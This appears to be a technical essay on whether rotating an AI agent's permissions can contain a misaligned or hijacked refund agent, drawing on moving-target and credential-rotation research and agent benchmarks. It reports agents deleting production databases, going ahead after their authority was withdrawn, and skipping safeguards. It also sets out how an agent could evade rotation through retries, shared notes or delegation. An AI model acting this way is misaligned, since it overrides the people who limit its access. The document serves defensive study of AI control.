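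A rotating policy can permit a request at 09:00 and refuse an identical one at 10:00, which the third premise seems to overlook. But the outcome then depends on when the request arrived, not on whether it was harmful. The agent can choose when to send a fraudulent refund, whereas the timing of the shop's legitimate refunds depends on when customers complain. Refusing requests at random doesn't help either. If the gate permits half of all payment requests, it permits half of the fraudulent ones, and the agent can resend the rest.

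A person who checked each payment could do better by bringing in new facts, for instance by phoning the courier.

### What mutation can still disrupt

The argument applies only to permissions that the task needs. The refund agent never needs the payroll system, so the shop can change payroll access without delaying a refund. An agent that wanted to get into the payroll system would have to search for a way in, and what it learned could go out of date. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) includes this kind of search in a threat model for agents, where the attacker maps the limits by watching which actions succeed and which fail.

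The model predicts how much mutation would slow such a search. Suppose a badly written payroll rule admits anyone who presents one particular role name out of 20, and the agent can forge role names. On average, it needs 10.5 tries if the name stays the same, and 20 if the shop changes it after every try. The benefit could be much larger if the agent had to make several discoveries in a row within one mutation interval, as in the incremental attack. Mutation is useful for weaknesses that nobody has noticed, since the shop can simply correct a faulty rule it knows about.

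Grant rotation also hinders plans that need several permissions at once. Suppose it switches each permission on in half of all hours, at random and independently of the others. A plan that needs r permissions in the same hour has a 1/2ʳ chance of getting them in any given hour, so the average wait is 2ʳ hours. If the agent can use the permissions one after another, it waits an average of two hours for each, or 2r hours in total. With five permissions, the average wait is 32 hours if the agent needs them all at once and 10 hours if it can use them in turn. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern for combined defences. The attacker's difficulty multiplies if the attacker has to break all the defences together, but only adds up if the attacker can test each one separately.

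Few harmful plans need all their permissions at the same time. One that does might involve a large payment that requires a confirmation code, which arrives by email and expires after ten minutes. An agent that never has access to the mailbox and the payment system in the same hour cannot complete this payment, but it also cannot make a legitimate refund of the same size. Stealing customers' addresses through the agent's notes does not require access to two systems in the same hour.

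Takashita found that rotation only slightly slows a process that can move in stages. In a simulated network of 16,384 nodes with 14 links each, a process starting at one node reached 99% of the nodes in 11 steps when every link was always live, and in 14 steps when each node had only one live link at a time, in rotation.

A fixed rule against certain combinations of actions does better against staged plans. In Muruaga's system, the gate records the agent's actions during a session and blocks prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company. To test the system against a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's calls directly into the agent's run. The rate of successful data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four task areas, though the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The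 guarantee holds only if the list of bad combinations is complete and the attacker cannot continue a plan from one session to the next. An agent that saved addresses in its notes and emailed them in a later session would break the second condition.

### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements that a moving defence must meet to be effective. Let D be the part of the system that moves, D(t) its state at time t, and F the part that stays fixed. The requirements use two measures from information theory. Entropy, H(D), is the attacker's uncertainty about D in bits, so eight equally likely states give 3 bits. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much X reveals about Y, and is zero if X reveals nothing.

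- Coverage: I(D; F) = 0, and an attacker cannot succeed using F alone.
- Unpredictability: H(D) is much greater than zero.
- Timeliness: I(D(t₀ + T); D(τ)) = 0 for every time τ up to t₀, where t₀ is the attacker's last chance to observe the system and T is the time the attack takes. Nothing the attacker has seen reveals the state of the system when the attack lands.

Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing. A defence that moves 80% of a company's data is no better than one that moves 50% if both leave the valuable data where it was. Their example is Windows, where many attacks targeted some widely used program libraries because the libraries' addresses were not randomised.

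For the refund agent, F contains whatever the shop leaves permanently available so that refunds can go through. If this includes payments, the agent can commit fraud using F alone, and the defence fails on coverage. The shop can achieve coverage by moving payments too, but it will then refuse some customers who are owed money.

Unpredictability normally depends on hiding the current state. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows every configuration the defender might use, so the defender only has to hide which one is active. It also notes that a fixed rotation with known timing can reveal the active configuration. But an agent has to know which permissions are active to work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a server can notify the agent's software when the server's list of tools changes. *MCP*,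 a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a case where the software ignores these notices. If a server offers only a login tool at first and adds others after the login, the model doesn't get them until the user restarts the session.

Leaving the change unannounced would not hide it for long. According to the software vendor WorkOS, a server using the same protocol returns an "insufficient_scope" error when it refuses a call for lack of permission. This error reveals to the agent that the permission is missing. For an agent that has the current list, the entropy of the current state is zero, however many states the defender chose from.

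The next interval's permissions can stay secret. This could disrupt a plan with a deadline, because the agent would not know whether it could finish in time. It would not hinder an agent that used each permission whenever it became available.

Timeliness fails for a different reason. The defender has to move after the attacker observes the system and before the attacker acts. If the agent tests a permission by making the fraudulent payment, it observes and does harm in the same call, so the defender has no time to move. If it reads the tool list first, the defender has time, but an honest refund also needs the permissions to stay unchanged between reading the list and making the call, and any interval long enough for the honest call is long enough for the fraudulent one. Hobson and colleagues considered poor timing the greatest flaw in the techniques they had seen, and blamed it on defenders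 who had not worked out what the attacker would do and when. With an authorised agent, the shop could know both exactly and still have no suitable moment to move.

### Restarting the agent

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the few moving target designs for AI systems. The design replaces the running software instead of its permissions. It uses a controller for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in packaged units called containers and groups them into pods. At a set interval, or when something looks abnormal, the controller destroys a pod and starts a new one from the original image, the stored template for its software. The new pod has a new network address and empty memory.

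Pod rotation should work well against an intruder who has planted a program in the container, because the program disappears with the old pod and the intruder has to break in again. Sheriff and colleagues propose measuring how long this removal takes, which should roughly match the rotation interval, but they report no experiment. They also acknowledge that a fast "smash and grab" attack may finish before the restart, and that very frequent restarts could destroy evidence of an intruder who keeps coming back.

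For the refund agent, the original image is the agent itself. The new pod runs the same model with the same instructions and role, and any new credentials carry the same permissions. If training had left the model with an aim the shop would reject, the restarted copy would have it too.

A hijacked agent falls in between. The restart clears the attacker's text from the model's working context, but if the text is in a customer's order record, the new copy will read it the next time it opens that order. The agent's own notes may also survive, because the controller leaves permanent storage unchanged by default. Takashita inventoried a coding agent from the inside and found six channels through which it could survive a context reset. None was the network, so disconnecting the agent would not have closed any of them.

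ADA can also change what a workload may use. In one sample policy, the controller responds to an alert about heavy use of graphics processors by installing a hardened image and removing the workload's access to those processors. An equivalent policy for the refund agent would have to withdraw its payment permission, since a restart alone would leave that permission in place.

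## How often permissions would have to change

How often permissions would have to change depends on how long attacks take, because the change has to come before the attack succeeds. *MTD-Playground*, published in July 2026, changed the paths between machines on a small test network every 10, 20 or 30 seconds and calculated how often three kinds of attack would succeed. Like an authorised agent, one attack starts from valid credentials and another uses a connection that the network already trusts.

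### Network paths that change every few seconds

The test network has four switches and five machines: the attacker's computer, a public web server, an internal application server, a database and an ordinary user's workstation. A central controller sets the routes. At each change, it randomly picks one of the available paths between two machines, regardless of speed. The attacker wants to copy data out of the database and knows that the network changes, but doesn't know its layout or when it will change.

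In the first attack, the attacker uses a software flaw to run code on the web server, then has to scan once to find the application server and again to find the database. The second attack is server-side request forgery, in which the attacker gets the web server to send requests to the application server. The application server trusts that connection, so the attacker can skip one of the scans. The third attack starts with stolen credentials. Logging in is quicker than exploiting a flaw, but the attacker still has to find the internal machines.

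| Paths change every | Software flaw | Trusted connection | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| 20 seconds | 36% | 60% | 49% |
| 30 seconds | 54% | 73% | 64% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers ran the attacks with real traffic, but they did not get these success rates by counting successes. They calculated them from reconnaissance accuracy, the chance that the result of a scan is still correct when the attack lands. If T is the mutation interval, then

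accuracy = (T − scanning time − attack time) / T.

They assumed that scanning takes 3 seconds and the attack takes 5, or 3 with stolen credentials. With stolen credentials and a ten-second interval, the accuracy is (10 − 3 − 3) / 10, or 40%. The attacker has to succeed within the interval twice, once to reach the application server and once to reach the database, so the success rate is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The attack over the trusted connection has to do so only once, so its success rate equals the accuracy.

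These rates are for a single attempt. The researchers also calculated how long the attack would take if the attacker kept rescanning until it worked. With stolen credentials, it would take 160 seconds on average on a network that changed every ten seconds, compared with 63 on one that never changed. The results also depend heavily on the attacker's assumed speed. An attacker who needed 2 seconds to scan and 1 to log in would succeed 49% of the time against changes every ten seconds, as often as the slower attacker does against changes every twenty.

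An AI agent that already has access is faster still. Suppose the refund agent reads its list of tools and sends a payment one second later. By the same formula, it would succeed 90% of the time if permissions changed every ten seconds, even if every change removed the payment permission. To cut that to 20%, the shop would have to change permissions every 1.25 seconds, and four out of five honest refunds would then fail as well.

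The experiment avoided this problem because it moved paths and left permissions alone. Legitimate traffic followed whichever path the controller had chosen, and the researchers recorded no interruptions in ten runs. Latency between the outside world and the web server rose from 5.2 milliseconds to 9.1 when the paths changed every ten seconds, 7.9 when they changed every twenty and 7.3 when they changed every thirty. Inside the network, latency fell on only one of the two links, although the paper concludes that moving the paths reduces internal latency. On the other link, between the web server and the application server, it rose from 1.9 to 4.7 milliseconds with changes every ten seconds.

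Movement can still catch an attacker who always has up-to-date information, if a wrong step has serious consequences. *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (Qian, Fu and Zhu, 2020) models an attacker who scans the network before every step and so knows where all the intrusion detectors are. The defender reshuffles the detectors at fixed intervals, at the same moment as the attacker acts, so the attacker can run into a detector that has only just arrived. The defender then blocks the attacker from the network.

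A refused payment usually has no consequences for an agent, so it can try again. The shop could suspend the agent after any refusal, but rotating grants would cause most refusals, so the shop would keep suspending an honest agent.

### FlipIt and the holder who gets the new key

Security researchers have also studied how often a defender should replace something that an attacker keeps stealing. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password that the attacker steals and the defender resets. Either player can take control at any moment and keeps it until the other moves. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time spent in control, minus a fixed penalty for each move.

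Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. Call the defender's rate of moves α₀ and the attacker's α₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, then

attacker's share of the time = α₁ / (2α₀).

For example, if the shop resets a password every six hours and a thief steals it once a day, each six-hour period has a one-in-four chance of containing a theft. A theft comes at a random point in the period, so the thief then has the password for half the period on average. The thief therefore has it for 1/4 × 1/2, or one eighth, of the time, which is three hours a day. If the thief stole it every six hours and the shop reset it once a day, the shop would have control for one eighth of the time.

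Frequent resets can also make theft pointless. Van Dijk and colleagues measure the effort of a move in hours of control. Suppose stealing the password takes as much effort as three hours of control is worth to the thief. If resets happen more often than every six hours, each theft brings less than three hours of control on average, and the thief does better by giving up. This works only if resets take the defender little effort, so Van Dijk and colleagues recommend designing systems that are easy to refresh.

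The result assumes a thief who learns nothing during the game. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues considered a thief who finds out when the last reset happened. If resets follow a fixed schedule, this thief can steal the password right after each one and hold it almost all the time. They advise defenders to vary the timing, or to reset so often that even a well-timed theft isn't worthwhile. In the example, the second option would mean resetting the password more often than every three hours.

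An authorised agent is in a better position than any of these thieves, because the shop gives it the new credential. In the terms of the game, the agent moves right after every move by the defender. If the shop replaces the refund agent's token every hour and its software delivers the new one a second later, the agent is in control for 3,599 of every 3,600 seconds, or 99.97% of the time. If the shop replaced the token every minute, the agent would still be in control 98% of the time. Random timing makes no difference, since the agent doesn't have to guess when the next token will come. No interval is short enough to make the agent give up, because the threshold is a multiple of the cost of a move, which is zero for the agent.

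Grant rotation does reduce the agent's time in control. If the payment permission is present in 20% of intervals, the agent controls payments 20% of the time, whether the intervals last a minute or a day. Time in control is a fair measure for some harms. For example, an agent that reads customers' messages as they arrive would see about a fifth of them. But van Dijk and colleagues intended the model for attackers who want lasting control, not a "one-time mission". Deleting a database or sending one large payment takes only a moment of control, so how soon the agent gets control matters more for these harms.

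### How long an agent waits for a permission

Suppose the shop redraws the agent's permissions at every change, and each permission has a 20% chance of being present, independently of the others and of earlier draws. The chance that a particular permission is missing from ten draws in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A harm that needs only that permission therefore has about an 89% chance of becoming possible within ten draws. On average, the permission first appears on draw 1/0.2, or the fifth.

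An agent waits longer for several permissions at once than for the same permissions in turn, and the difference is much larger when each is present a fifth of the time than when each is present half the time. The chance that three are all present in any one interval is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the average wait is 125 intervals. Using the three in turn takes an average of 15 intervals, or 13 if the agent can take two steps in the same interval whenever both permissions are present. Bowers and colleagues use the same difference when they suggest splitting a secret key across several servers, so that a thief has to control all of them. *FlipThem* extends the FlipIt game to several resources at once.

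| Permissions change every | One permission | Three in turn, at most | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 15 hours | 5 days |
| 1 day | 5 days | 15 days | 4 months |

Faster changes protected the test network better because they made the attacker's scan go out of date sooner. In the shop, they would make the harm happen sooner, because the agent doesn't rely on old information and each change gives it another chance to get the permission it wants. If the shop drew the permissions once and never changed them, there would be an 80% chance that the agent could never make a payment. With ten draws, that chance falls to 11%.

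The agent would have to wait just as long to do legitimate work. A refund needs the order database, the payment system and the mailbox in turn, so with hourly changes it could take 15 hours on average. A task that needed only one permission would still have an 11% chance of being unfinished after ten hours. Granting permissions more often would shorten these delays but quickly remove the protection. If each permission were present 80% of the time, the agent would wait an average of 1.25 intervals for one permission and only about two for all three at once.

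Short intervals help when an agent must hold a permission for longer than one interval to do harm. Suppose copying the customer database takes half an hour without a break, and the shop redraws permissions every ten minutes. The agent needs the permission in three intervals in a row, which takes 155 intervals on average, or about 26 hours. An agent that can copy the database in pieces needs only three separate intervals, which takes about two and a half hours on average. The same schedule would delay a nightly backup that cannot resume after a break.

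### How quickly a cloud service can change a permission

To interrupt a harmful operation, the shop would have to change permissions at intervals shorter than the operation. Many cloud services cannot change permissions that fast because they keep using earlier decisions. An access token typically shows that its holder passed a check some time ago, and services may accept it until it expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares such a token to a cached copy of a permission, which can be out of date. Policy changes also take time to reach every data centre.

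The table draws on Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, Microsoft's documentation for its identity service Entra, AWS's *API Operations*, and the tests in Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (2026).

| Change | Time until it takes full effect |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud: edit an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: change who is in a group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer |
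| Google: delete an API key | 8 to 23 minutes in ten trials |
| Google: delete a service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Microsoft Entra: disable an account | Up to 1 hour with ordinary tokens, up to 15 minutes with continuous evaluation |
| Microsoft Entra: change group membership or conditional access rules | Up to a day, or 2 hours in some cases |
| AWS: let a role's temporary credentials expire | 15 minutes at the shortest setting, 12 hours at the longest |

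Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes but found that this made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". It now uses continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service notifies other services of important events, such as a password reset or a disabled account. Because these notices can end a session early, tokens can last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) compares this with 60 to 90 minutes for normal tokens and cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good.

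Microsoft has extended the system to some software identities, the kind an agent would use. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a supported application can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the company's main data interface, within minutes once an administrator disables or deletes it or Microsoft rates it high-risk. That helps with shutting an agent down, but grant rotation has to remove one permission and leave the others working.

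Slow changes can also leave the agent with the wrong permissions for the current interval. According to Google Cloud, adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them. Suppose the shop uses groups to move its agent from payments to email at 10:00. The agent may gain access to the mailbox within minutes but keep its payment permission, possibly for hours. It would then have both permissions at once, which the rotation was supposed to prevent. Google also warns that while a policy change spreads, a revoked role may keep working and a newly granted one may not work yet.

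During these delays, access can continue intermittently. Leon deleted Google API keys and kept sending three to five requests a second with each. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. An agent whose call was refused could therefore repeat it until it reached a server that had not yet received the change. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon points out that a company issuing a separate key for each job would have to wait 23 minutes after deleting a key to be sure it no longer worked.

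These delays don't apply to every system. If the decision point behind the shop's own gate always uses the newest policy, the shop could change the refund agent's permissions every second. This requires an extra check on every call, which *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers acceptable in most cases. As an alternative, the paper suggests tokens that expire after about five minutes, though renewing them also slows the agent down. Outside the shop's own gate, the cloud provider determines how quickly changes take effect. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes are not always visible immediately and that customers must design their applications to allow for the delay.

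### Counting calls instead of seconds

A delay that hardly matters for a person can matter a lot for an agent, which can do much more in the same time. Parakhin multiplies the agent's speed by the lifetime of its token to get the number of calls it can make after someone revokes its access. In one minute, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000.

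Parakhin therefore proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of calls. In a simulation with an agent making 100 calls in each time step, a token that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls after revocation. Checking the token's status as the agent used it reduced this to 2,400. Sending a revocation notice immediately still allowed 500, because the notice took five steps to arrive. A credential limited to 50 calls allowed 50, and this limit would hold however fast the agent worked.

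The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent may be able to exceed it by delegating work to others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two other agents. Each of them may buy one, so they end up buying two. The paper's solution is a shared count. An agent must reserve part of the allowance before buying, and the system checks what is left and reserves it in a single step so that two agents cannot both take the last item.

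Limiting a credential by number of calls suits agents better than limiting it by time, but it has the same weakness as credential rotation. After 50 calls, the agent asks for a new credential and gets one unless somebody has decided to revoke its access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow authority, and notes that rotation has to account for the agent's behaviour as well as the credential's lifetime. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, because fifty database lookups may do no damage and a single call can delete the database.

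### How quickly agents have deleted data

Agents have deleted valuable data in several documented cases. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database. Parakhin cites this as an example of the danger of slow revocation, but the comparison is doubtful. The formula counts calls made after someone has revoked an agent's access, and nobody had revoked the Replit agent's access, so even instant revocation would not have prevented the deletion.

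In a similar case in April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Even if someone had edited the access policy the moment the deletion began, a typical change on Google Cloud would have taken effect nearly two minutes after the deletion ended. The shortest-lived role credentials that AWS issues last a hundred times as long as the deletion.

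This agent may not have been strictly authorised. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was doing a routine task for the start-up PocketOS when it found an access key in the company's code and used it. If so, nobody had deliberately given it that key, and ordinary credential rotation might have helped, because the key could have expired before the agent found it.

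Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had been given access to the production server.

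Fast rotation might have limited the damage in a slower case. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who lost that many files, allegedly to the coding agent Claude Code. At a steady pace, this is about 470 files a second, so removing the agent's permission to delete after ten seconds would have saved about 43,000 files. Removing it after two minutes would have saved none. Rotation would also interrupt a large deletion that the developer wanted.

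Even a fast enough system cannot always stop an agent partway through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. The service carrying out the request has to stop it. Revocation also cannot recall information that has already reached its recipient. If a deletion takes only one command, the deployer has no later call to refuse.

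*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases like these, in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Grant rotation could prevent some of these mistakes by chance. If an agent may delete data in only 20% of intervals, a mistaken deletion has an 80% chance of failing, provided the agent doesn't try again. It would always fail if the agent never had the permission. The 80% chance is the same whether permissions change every ten seconds or every day.

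## What changing permissions costs the agent

After a refusal, an agent has to find out what it may still do. This search can slow down honest refunds as well as misuse, so changing permissions is worthwhile for the shop only if it slows misuse much more than it slows honest work.

### How people and agents relearn their permissions

Suppose the shop withdraws the payment permission at 10:00 without announcing it. A human clerk finds that the payment button no longer works, looks for a message about it, asks a colleague and perhaps phones the IT desk. If this takes five minutes and the clerk earns $30 an hour, it costs the shop $2.50.

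An agent has quicker ways to find out which permissions it has. If its software sends an up-to-date list of tools with every request, the agent can read the list. Otherwise, it can make a call and read the error. In the access control system built by Sharma and Grossman, the error describes the denied access. They expect denials in normal operation, partly because agents explore what they can do. The deployer chooses how an agent responds. In one mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, called "YOLO", a language model works out which permission is missing and grants it, and the agent repeats the call until it succeeds. Rotating grants would achieve nothing in this mode, because every refusal would lead to a new grant.

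A failed attempt costs very little. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* (November 2026) lists these prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's leading public model: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for storing new input, $0.20 for rereading input stored recently, and $40 for output. Suppose the refund agent's conversation is 20,000 tokens long, and a call and its error message take 100 tokens each. Rereading the conversation costs 0.4 cents, writing the call costs another 0.4, and storing the call and the error costs 0.2. The total is 1 cent, so the cost of the clerk's five minutes would cover 250 attempts. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens before the call would add about 4 cents. On the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, an attempt without reasoning costs about 0.03 cents.

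An agent that can run code can write a script to make the tool calls instead of using the model for each attempt. At the request rate in Leon's tests of deleted Google keys, the script could try 40 different tools in about ten seconds.

Copies of an agent can also share what they find. If 20 copies have the same permissions, each can try two of the 40 tools and write the results in a shared note. Staff can do this too, but each person has to notice and remember the message, whereas the software can put the note into every copy's next request. The shop could make the note less useful by choosing each copy's permissions separately at random. But if each copy had a 20% chance of holding the payment permission, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 had it, and the others could pass their payments to that copy.

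### One permission change during a refund

The same change can also interrupt legitimate work. At 09:59 the refund agent looks up the kettle order and confirms the double charge. At 10:00 it sends the payment, but the gate rejects it. The agent must then repeat the call, change it or give up.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches the agent's response to the kind of error. An agent should repeat a call after a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, and correct the call if the error names a wrong value. After a permission denial, it should stop and inform the user, because neither repeating nor changing the call will help. Grant rotation undermines this last rule, because the same payment may succeed at 11:00. An agent that stops, as it should after an ordinary denial, leaves the customer unpaid, while one that keeps trying looks as if it is probing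 for access.

The way the software presents an error also affects whether the agent recovers. Woo and colleagues studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared only in the ordinary tool result, five of six mid-sized models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was correct. On one public benchmark, adding a note that described the failed call and recommended the next step raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On another, the note made no measurable difference. The shop could add a note that payments will be available again at 11:00, but this would help a fraudulent refund go through as much as an honest one.

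An agent that doesn't stop may make a new plan, such as looking for another payment tool, offering store credit or emailing a member of staff. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) warns that such plans can leave out a safeguard. In its example, an agent has to scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading the file. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner, or it might upload the file without an equivalent check. Rotation could cause the same problem in the shop. If the agent loses access to the fraud-checking service for an hour but can still make payments, it may skip the check to finish the refund. Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe models working around blocked access instead of stopping.

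The failed call, the retries and the new plan stay in the conversation, and the software sends them again with every later request. If they add 1,600 tokens, each later request costs only about 0.03 cents more at the cached-input price, which applies as long as the provider can still reuse its cached work.

### Prompt caching and changed tool lists

A language model does not store earlier requests, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation each time, with new material at the end. The model's calculations for each token depend on the tokens before it. With prompt caching, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations for the beginning of a request if that part has not changed.

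A change near the beginning makes all the later calculations unusable. Anthropic's system puts the tool definitions first, then the deployer's standing instructions, then the messages. If the shop edits a tool's name, description or parameters, or removes the tool from the list, the model has to process the entire conversation again. The extra cost is

cost per change = tokens reprocessed × (full price − cached price).

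When caching is on, Anthropic bills reprocessed input at the price for storing new input, so the full price for Fable 5.2 is $10 per million tokens. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, one change costs

100,000 × ($10 − $0.20) / 1,000,000 = $0.98.

The same change costs $0.48 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.24 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over eight hours on Fable 5.2 with a conversation of this length, changing an agent's tools every hour would add $7.84, and changing them every minute would add about $470, assuming the agent calls the model at least once a minute. Stored input normally expires after five minutes without use, so a change adds little cost for an agent that calls the model less often than that. Reprocessed tokens also count towards the deployer's usage limit, unlike cached tokens.

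In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from caching in more than 500 research sessions on four models, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. For comparison, they put a new random identifier at the start of each request, which prevented caching just as a constantly changing tool list would. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first word of a reply by 6% to 31%. By these figures, changing the tool list before every request would make OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about five times as expensive to run, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1.7 times as expensive. The increase could be larger now, because cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

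Deployers can now avoid most of this cost. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a trial feature that lets them add or withdraw a tool through a message at the end of the conversation. The original tool list doesn't change, so the cache still works. The message only changes which tools the model sees, so the gate must still block calls to withdrawn tools.

The table compares three ways for an agent on Fable 5.2 to learn of a change, assuming the added message is 50 tokens long.

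| How the agent learns of the change | 20,000-token conversation | 100,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The shop edits the tool list | 19.6 cents | 98 cents |
| The shop adds a message at the end | 0.05 cents | 0.05 cents |
| The agent tries a call and the gate refuses it | 1 cent | 2.6 cents |

With the method that uses the fewest tokens, token use is no longer a serious objection to changing permissions. It also doesn't hinder misuse, because the added message informs every agent, whatever its aims.

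### What agents do when access changes during a task

The larger drawback is unfinished work. There is little direct evidence on this for moving target defense, the least explored defense in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. The survey's warning about instability also covers non-determinism, where an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task. The survey adds that access control can break long tasks by wrongly blocking the agent, and that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

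The closest measurements come from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a record. The models' instructions allowed the change only while an approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts it depended on.

In one arm of the study, a gate checked for approval at the moment of each change and blocked any change that had lost it. In 42 of each model's runs, the agent could still finish properly, for example by refreshing an outdated fact or completing a missing step. In another arm, nothing blocked the agent, so the result depended on whether it noticed it had lost its authority. The last two columns of the table count the runs in which it went ahead without authority, out of 36 for each model except Fable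 5.

| Model | Finished properly after a recoverable change (of 42) | Went ahead without authority, no notice | Went ahead without authority, after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 | 34 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 26 | 15 |

No model finished properly in more than about 71% of the recoverable cases, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 completed all 72 of their undisturbed tasks. Fable 5 has smaller totals in the last two columns because Anthropic's service refused some requests. Thirteen such refusals also count as failures in its first column.

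Notifying agents of the change made a large difference for the three strongest models. Giving agents a tool to check the approval was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and went ahead without authority in 2. Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 and went ahead without authority in 22. A deployer who rotates permissions should announce each change, because many agents won't check for themselves.

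Agents also coped well when their instructions named an alternative. In a second experiment, they fixed a software bug and then tried to publish the result to a live system, but Santos-Grueiro had silently withdrawn their permission. The instructions named a separate test system as the fallback. After the refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published there in 11 of 12 runs. The refund agent has no such fallback, because a customer who is owed $60 needs the payment itself.

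Tests with failing tools suggest that an agent completes far fewer tasks when it has to find its own alternative. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. In some runs a tool failed once and then worked again. In others it stayed broken, and the agent had to find another route or, if none existed, stop properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed, but only 27% when a tool visibly and permanently failed. Adding a warning to its instructions that tools might fail raised this to 39.5%.

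Across the nine models, agents with the warning recovered from 81% of visible temporary failures but only 38% of visible permanent ones. For a refund that takes two minutes, losing a permission for an hour is effectively permanent, while losing it for ten seconds is more like a temporary fault. Short intervals might therefore disrupt honest agents less, but they also give a misbehaving agent another chance at the permission sooner.

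Zhu and colleagues also measured wasted effort. For a task that the agent completes after a failure, their recovery cost is

1 − (fewest tool calls needed / tool calls made).

The cost is 0.5 if the agent made six calls when three would have been enough, and 1 if it never completes the task. After visible temporary failures, Sonnet 4.6 had an average cost of 0.49 without the warning and 0.23 with it. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery.

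Other tests had similar results. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting just 10% of tool calls noticeably reduced performance. If calls arrived at random times, a grant rotation that left each permission available 80% of the time would refuse 20% of them, twice that rate. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents more than four thousand functions and made some suddenly unavailable, but kept every task solvable. The agents still struggled to form backup plans and carry them out.

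Newer models may recover better than most of the models tested. But an agent with aims of its own runs on the same kind of model, so better recovery would also help it get around a change.

### The cost ratio

Whether a policy mutation pays depends on the ratio

added cost of misuse / added cost of honest work.

Refused calls are a better measure of an attacker's effort than money, because each one takes time and may attract attention. The shop pays for the agent's tokens whether a refund is honest or fraudulent, so someone who hijacks the agent pays nothing for its retries.

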